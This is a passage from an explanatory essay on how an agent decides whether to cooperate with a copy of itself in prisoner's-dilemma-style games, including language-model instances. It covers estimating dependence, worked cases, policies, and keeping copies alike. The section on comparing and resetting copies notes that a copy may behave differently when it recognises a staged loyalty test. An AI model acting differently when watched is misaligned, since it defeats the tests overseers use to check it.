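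The original should count its kindness toward the copy in its own payoffs, and not again as dependence between their choices. But a copy that cooperates out of kindness does so whatever the original chooses, which gives a selfish original more reason to defect in the 5/3/1/0 game.

Resemblance may encourage cooperation without changing anyone's estimate of how much the two choices depend on each other. In *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas*, a University of Delaware thesis, participants rated how likely they would be to cooperate with partners shown in photographs. They were more willing when the partner's face resembled their own and when the game had a lower threshold. Fischer's theory also predicts that the effect of similarity depends on the threshold, but the thesis found no evidence of this, so people may simply be nicer to those who look like them.

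### Which differences to keep

For programs, the best evidence of differences between copies comes from comparing code, settings and logs. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy of an agent built on a language model would need the same base model, the same quantization (the numerical precision of its weights), the same surrounding software and the same instructions. For people, the evidence comes from diaries, friends and medical records. Any list of differences is biased towards what somebody noticed, so it will include visible differences such as hats and omit hidden ones such as missing neurons.

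We can decide which differences to strike out by testing them one at a time. For example, we can run the original in the copy's room, or give it the copy's last conversation to read, and see whether its choice changes. If its choice stays the same over many trials, we can probably strike out that difference. But the trials only show how the original responds, and a damaged copy may be more sensitive to its surroundings.

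Asking the agent what influenced it is easier but less reliable. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, the explanations were incomplete. A harmless difference can start to matter once an agent thinks about it. For example, the original might decide that its blue hat lets it exploit a copy in red. The list should still include anything that only one of the two knows, such as a light showing that the other has already chosen.

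### Estimating q_C and q_D

The most direct evidence is how often the two agents have agreed on similar choices. The original should sort these cases by its own choice. Suppose the two have faced 40 comparable dilemmas. The original cooperated in 36, and the copy also cooperated in 32 of those, so q_C is about 0.89. The original defected in the other four, and the copy cooperated in one, so q_D is 0.25. In the 5/3/1/0 game, cooperating is then worth 2.67 and defecting 2.00.

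The figure for q_D rests on only four cases. If the copy had cooperated in two of them instead of one, defecting would be worth 3.00 and the advice would reverse. An agent that nearly always makes the same choice has little evidence about what its copy does when it makes the other one.

The cases must also resemble the present one. If half the dilemmas had generous payoffs and half had harsh ones, two unconnected agents might both cooperate in the generous cases and both defect in the harsh ones. Their choices would look dependent in the pooled record, but the original can already see which kind of dilemma it faces.

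Trial runs can provide more cases if someone can save both agents and restart them. They mislead when the agents recognise a test or have nothing at stake. They can also reveal too much. If the original learns that the copy cooperated in 95 of 100 runs of this very dilemma, it can already predict the copy well, and its own choice adds almost no evidence about what the copy will do. It is safer to run the trials on other dilemmas and tell the original only how often the copy matched each of its choices.

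Comparing reasons helps when there are few past cases. If both agents cooperate because they have compared R with P, they will probably do so again in a new setting. But two agents can give the same reasons and weigh them differently, and a shared reason to cooperate may not be the one that decides their choices. It helps to consider q_D first, by having the original imagine that it has just defected and ask what the copy has most likely done. If it expects the copy to be cooperating in that case, it has a reason to defect, however similar they are.

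### Seeing your own choice in other people

Hofstadter's postal game shows how badly someone can misjudge people he knows well. He asked twenty friends to make as much money as possible for themselves. Each would get $57 from playing the other nineteen if everyone cooperated, but only $19 if everyone defected. He wrongly expected most of them to see that they were all in the same position and to cooperate.

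Only six cooperated, and they got $15 each, while the fourteen defectors got $43 each. Hofstadter also misjudged individuals. He had predicted that Dorothy Denning would cooperate and her husband Peter would defect, but she defected and he cooperated. He had also been certain that Charles Brenner would defect, but Brenner cooperated.

None of the cooperators whose reasons he reports gave his own argument. Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. The philosopher Daniel Dennett preferred to be trusting, saying he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Chris Morgan flipped a coin. At least three of the six cooperators were therefore not reasoning as copies would, though someone who saw only those six might have concluded that they were.

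A friend who accepted Hofstadter's argument would in effect have been choosing for everyone else who accepted it. If everyone outside that group defects, each member earns $3 from every other member when the group cooperates, and $1 from each of the nineteen other players when it defects. Cooperating therefore earns more only if at least seven of the nineteen belong to the group. The reasons the friends gave suggest that hardly any of them did.

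*Social projection* is the tendency to expect others to choose as you do. Goel, Mason and Watts measured it with a Facebook survey in *Real and Perceived Attitude Agreement in Social Networks* (2010). They collected 12,163 cases in which two friends had both answered a yes-or-no political question and one had also guessed the other's answer. The friends agreed in 75% of cases, and the guesser thought they agreed in 80%. For a question that divides people evenly, the paper estimates that typical friends would agree 67% of the time and think they agreed 78% of the time.

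The 71% threshold of the symmetric 5/3/1/0 game lies between those two figures. If friends' choices in the game matched as often as their opinions do, cooperating would be worth 2.01 and defecting 2.32. Someone who relied on their impression of the friendship would calculate 2.34 for cooperating and 1.88 for defecting, and would wrongly cooperate.

Friends recognised agreement about 90% of the time but disagreement only 41% of the time, or 46% if they were close and discussed politics. Goel and colleagues also found that people with minority opinions overestimated agreement by 12 percentage points, compared with 9 for people with majority opinions. An original leaning towards an unusual choice should therefore be especially wary of its feeling that the copy will make the same choice.

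Some projection is reasonable, because your own choice is a sample of one from people like you. If you start out thinking every rate of cooperation among them is equally likely, you should put the chance that another of them cooperates at 2/3 after you cooperate and 1/3 after you defect. That difference of 1/3 is enough dependence to justify cooperating in the million-dollar game but not in the 5/3/1/0 game, where the expected payoff is 2.00 for cooperating and 2.33 for defecting. If you first learn that six of twenty similar people cooperated, the chance is 8/23 after you cooperate and 7/23 after you defect. The dependence falls to about 0.04, because your choice adds little to the twenty you have already seen.

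People expect others to choose as they do even where this expectation can only hurt them. In *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016) used a game in which a volunteer takes one imaginary electric shock. If neither player volunteers, both get two shocks, and a player who holds back while the other volunteers gets none, so each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Yet respondents who were 10 percentage points more willing to volunteer expected the person closest to them to be 5.5 points more willing too. The link was weaker for more distant acquaintances, but still positive.

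In another experiment, Krueger and colleagues told participants how likely the other person was to volunteer. A player who wanted to minimise their own shocks should always volunteer if that chance was 20% and never if it was 80%. Participants were only about 23 points less willing to volunteer at 80% than at 20%. So an original may estimate well what its copy will do and still give that estimate too little weight when it decides.

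Projection does not appear in every experiment. In *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings*, Berger (2018) offered 434 students in eleven groups a choice between a low and a high cash prize. Berger paid out only the prize that fewer people chose, to one randomly selected person who had chosen it. Players who assume that everyone will randomise as they do should choose the low prize about three quarters of the time, so that fewer people choose the high prize and it is the one paid out. The students chose the low prize 41% of the time when the prizes were €50 and €60, and 25% of the time when they were €20 and €100.

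This rules out one precise version of the theory, but not the simpler habit of expecting others to do what you do. Berger himself points out that the best way to randomise is hard to calculate, whereas comparing "we both cooperate" with "we both defect" is easy.

Language models can be even less careful. Kundu and colleagues told models that a similarity score existed but was currently unavailable, and gave them no evidence that the other player was like them. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated anyway.

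### How far the estimates can move

In the 5/3/1/0 game, cooperating beats defecting by 3q_C − 4q_D − 1 points. An error of 0.1 in q_C changes this margin by 0.3, and the same error in q_D changes it by 0.4. In the million-dollar game, the margin is $1,000,000 × (q_C − q_D) − $1,000, so errors of the same size in q_C and q_D change it by the same amount.

As a stress test, the original can assume that it overestimates agreement by as much as Goel, Mason and Watts's respondents did on evenly divided questions. It would then lower q_C by 0.11 and raise q_D by 0.11, which reduces the margin in the 5/3/1/0 game by 0.77. If the margin was smaller than that, the case for cooperating is not secure. The 0.11 comes from a study of friends' political opinions, so it is only a rough guide for copies.

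The size of the loss also depends on which mistake the original makes. In the 5/3/1/0 game, it loses 1.5 points on average by cooperating with a copy that turns out to choose independently and cooperate half the time, and 2 points by defecting against an exact copy. In the million-dollar game, the first mistake costs $1,000 and the second costs $999,000. Overestimating how alike the copies are is therefore a serious mistake in the first game but a minor one in the second.

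### Three worked cases

All the probabilities in these cases are assumptions. The original cares only about its own payoff and has not already worked out what it or the copy would do.

Suppose a deterministic program was copied a minute ago, and the copy is in a room with different furniture. The code is the same and the histories differ by only a minute, so the furniture is the only difference that might matter. Suppose there is a 96% chance that it doesn't affect the reasoning, in which case the two choose alike. In the other 4% of cases, the copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect whatever the original does. The probability that the copy cooperates is then 0.98 if the original cooperates (q_C) and 0.02 if the original defects (q_D).

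The original should cooperate in both games. In the 5/3/1/0 game the margin is 1.86, which easily passes the stress test. The furniture would have to disrupt the copy's reasoning more than 57% of the time before defecting became the better choice.

Two instances of one language model have the same weights, numerical precision and instructions. The original has spent the day helping with a budget, and the copy has been negotiating with a supplier who broke a promise. Either history could affect how much an instance trusts another player, so both histories stay on the list of factors.

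Suppose the developer has tested 200 pairs of instances with histories like these on the 5/3/1/0 game. The second instance cooperated in 132 of the 150 tests where the first cooperated, and in 22 of the 50 where the first defected, so the pairs agreed in 80% of the tests. If the original puts 0.8 into the symmetric formula, it gets 2.40 for cooperating and 1.80 for defecting, so it cooperates.

Estimating the two probabilities separately reverses the answer. q_C is 132/150, or 0.88, and q_D is 22/50, or 0.44. Cooperating is worth 2.64 and defecting 2.76, so the original should defect. The agreement rate was misleading because these instances usually cooperate, so a defector could often have exploited a cooperator.

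The decision is close. If the copy had cooperated in 20 of the 50 tests instead of 22, defecting would be worth 2.60 and the better choice would change. A wrong choice would matter little, since the options differ by only 0.12. If the same probabilities held in the million-dollar game, cooperating would be much better for the original.

A person was duplicated ten years ago, and she and her copy have since had different jobs, marriages and illnesses. She would find it hard to dismiss any of these differences as irrelevant to the decision, so she looks for what they have left unchanged. Suppose there is a 25% chance that both will still decide by the same reasoning, which neither has yet carried out. Otherwise, the copy cooperates 40% of the time regardless of what she does. The probability that the copy cooperates is then 0.55 if she cooperates (q_C) and 0.30 if she defects (q_D). The dependence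 is the difference, 0.25, which is within the range seen in the twin experiments.

She should defect in the 5/3/1/0 game and cooperate in the million-dollar game. The first answer would change only if the chance of shared reasoning rose from 25% to above 41%, and the second only if it fell below 0.1%. The chance could fall that low if she already knows what the shared reasoning recommends, because she would then learn nothing new from her choice.

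| Case | q_C | q_D | 5/3/1/0: cooperate | 5/3/1/0: defect | Million-dollar: cooperate | Million-dollar: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program after a minute | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2.94 | 1.08 | $980,000 | $21,000 |
| Two model instances | 0.88 | 0.44 | 2.64 | 2.76 | $880,000 | $441,000 |
| Person after ten years | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.65 | 2.20 | $550,000 | $301,000 |

Caring about her copy could also change her answer. If she values each of her copy's points at more than about 17% of one of her own, she should cooperate in the 5/3/1/0 game too. If the copy's choice didn't depend on hers at all, and it cooperated 40% of the time, she would need to value its points at more than 39%. Someone who saw her cooperate couldn't tell from that alone how much was due to caring about her copy and how much to reasoning about its choice.

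### Settling a policy before the split

An original that expects to be copied can decide beforehand what it and the copy will do. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a formal version of this. Before looking at its input, the agent considers every policy, meaning every way of assigning an action to each possible input. It calculates each policy's expected utility, picks the best policy, and takes the action that policy assigns to the input it receives.

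A policy of this kind can give the two agents different roles. Hofstadter describes a contest in which twenty people may each send a telegram to claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything if two or more reply. If each replies with probability 1/20, there is a 38% chance that exactly one does. Exact copies with identical inputs would do worse, because either all would reply or none would. If the original had decided before being copied that whichever copy woke up in room 7 would reply, that copy would be sure to win.

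The drawback of choosing a policy is the amount of planning it takes. With two actions and 20 possible inputs, there are more than a million policies to compare, and with 30 inputs there are more than a billion. The agent also has to foresee the inputs, because a policy that covers only rooms is no help if the copies wake up in a field.

A policy can also fail because one of the agents won't carry it out. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes a plan that would be rational to choose if you could choose whole plans from one that is rational to implement at every step. He finds that an agent following an attractive form of CDT would sometimes approve a plan but not carry it out. In the telegram contest there is little temptation to break the plan, because a second telegram from room 3 would ruin the winner without benefiting the sender. The earlier rule "blue defects, red cooperates"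 is more likely to be broken, because the copy in red would gain by disobeying it.

The two agents also cannot rely on the dependence between their choices to enforce the policy. Both remember the policy, and given that shared memory, one agent's choice is no further evidence of the other's. They need a setting that neither can change afterwards, but then the original will still cooperate after it learns that someone has tampered with its copy.

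### Matching inputs and execution

Giving both agents the same information in the same order slows the accumulation of differences between them. But people usually make copies to do different things, and two agents with identical inputs do the same work twice. Matching only what they see when they decide wastes less work. The two language model instances could each start with an empty context and read the same description of the dilemma. That would remove the effects of the budget and the broken promise, but also anything useful that either had learned, such as a warning that this opponent isn't really a copy.

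Matching fails when there are inputs that nobody thought to match, such as other users' requests on a shared server.

Deterministic execution prevents amplification from that source, but Thinking Machines Lab found that it makes programs slower, and it isn't available for brains. It also doesn't stop real differences in input from being amplified, since a deterministic program can respond very differently to two prompts that differ by a word.

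### Comparing and resetting copies

The two agents can also take the same tests from time to time. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) suggests checking the loyalties of software copies of human brains with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Short tests often miss differences. A copy that matches the original 90% of the time has a 35% chance of matching it on all ten questions of a test, and it takes 29 questions to bring that chance below 5%. A copy may also behave differently if it recognises a staged situation, and one that passes may change the next day.

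Shulman's remedy is to delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state. In the earlier model, where each agent's disposition flips about once in ten years, resetting both agents every year would keep dependence above 0.67, which is enough for both games. Resetting only the copy would not, because it would match the person as she was when she was duplicated ten years ago, and she has changed since. Engineers would have to reset her as well, or make a new copy from her as she is now.

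A reset destroys everything the copy has learned since the save. For a copied person, it may also amount to death. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers whether someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman expects groups of copies that accept deletion to outcompete those that don't. Resetting also preserves any flaw in the saved state, so every copy restored from it will have that flaw.

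Keeping copies alike may have disadvantages. *Shulman On Superorgs*, a critical response, disputes Shulman's view that using the same small file throughout a large system need be no worse than using different files in different places. The file stands for the copies' values. Storing one file is no harder than storing many, but a single set of values may not suit every job. A copy guarding a warehouse might do better if it were suspicious of strangers, while a copy selling the goods might do better if it trusted them.
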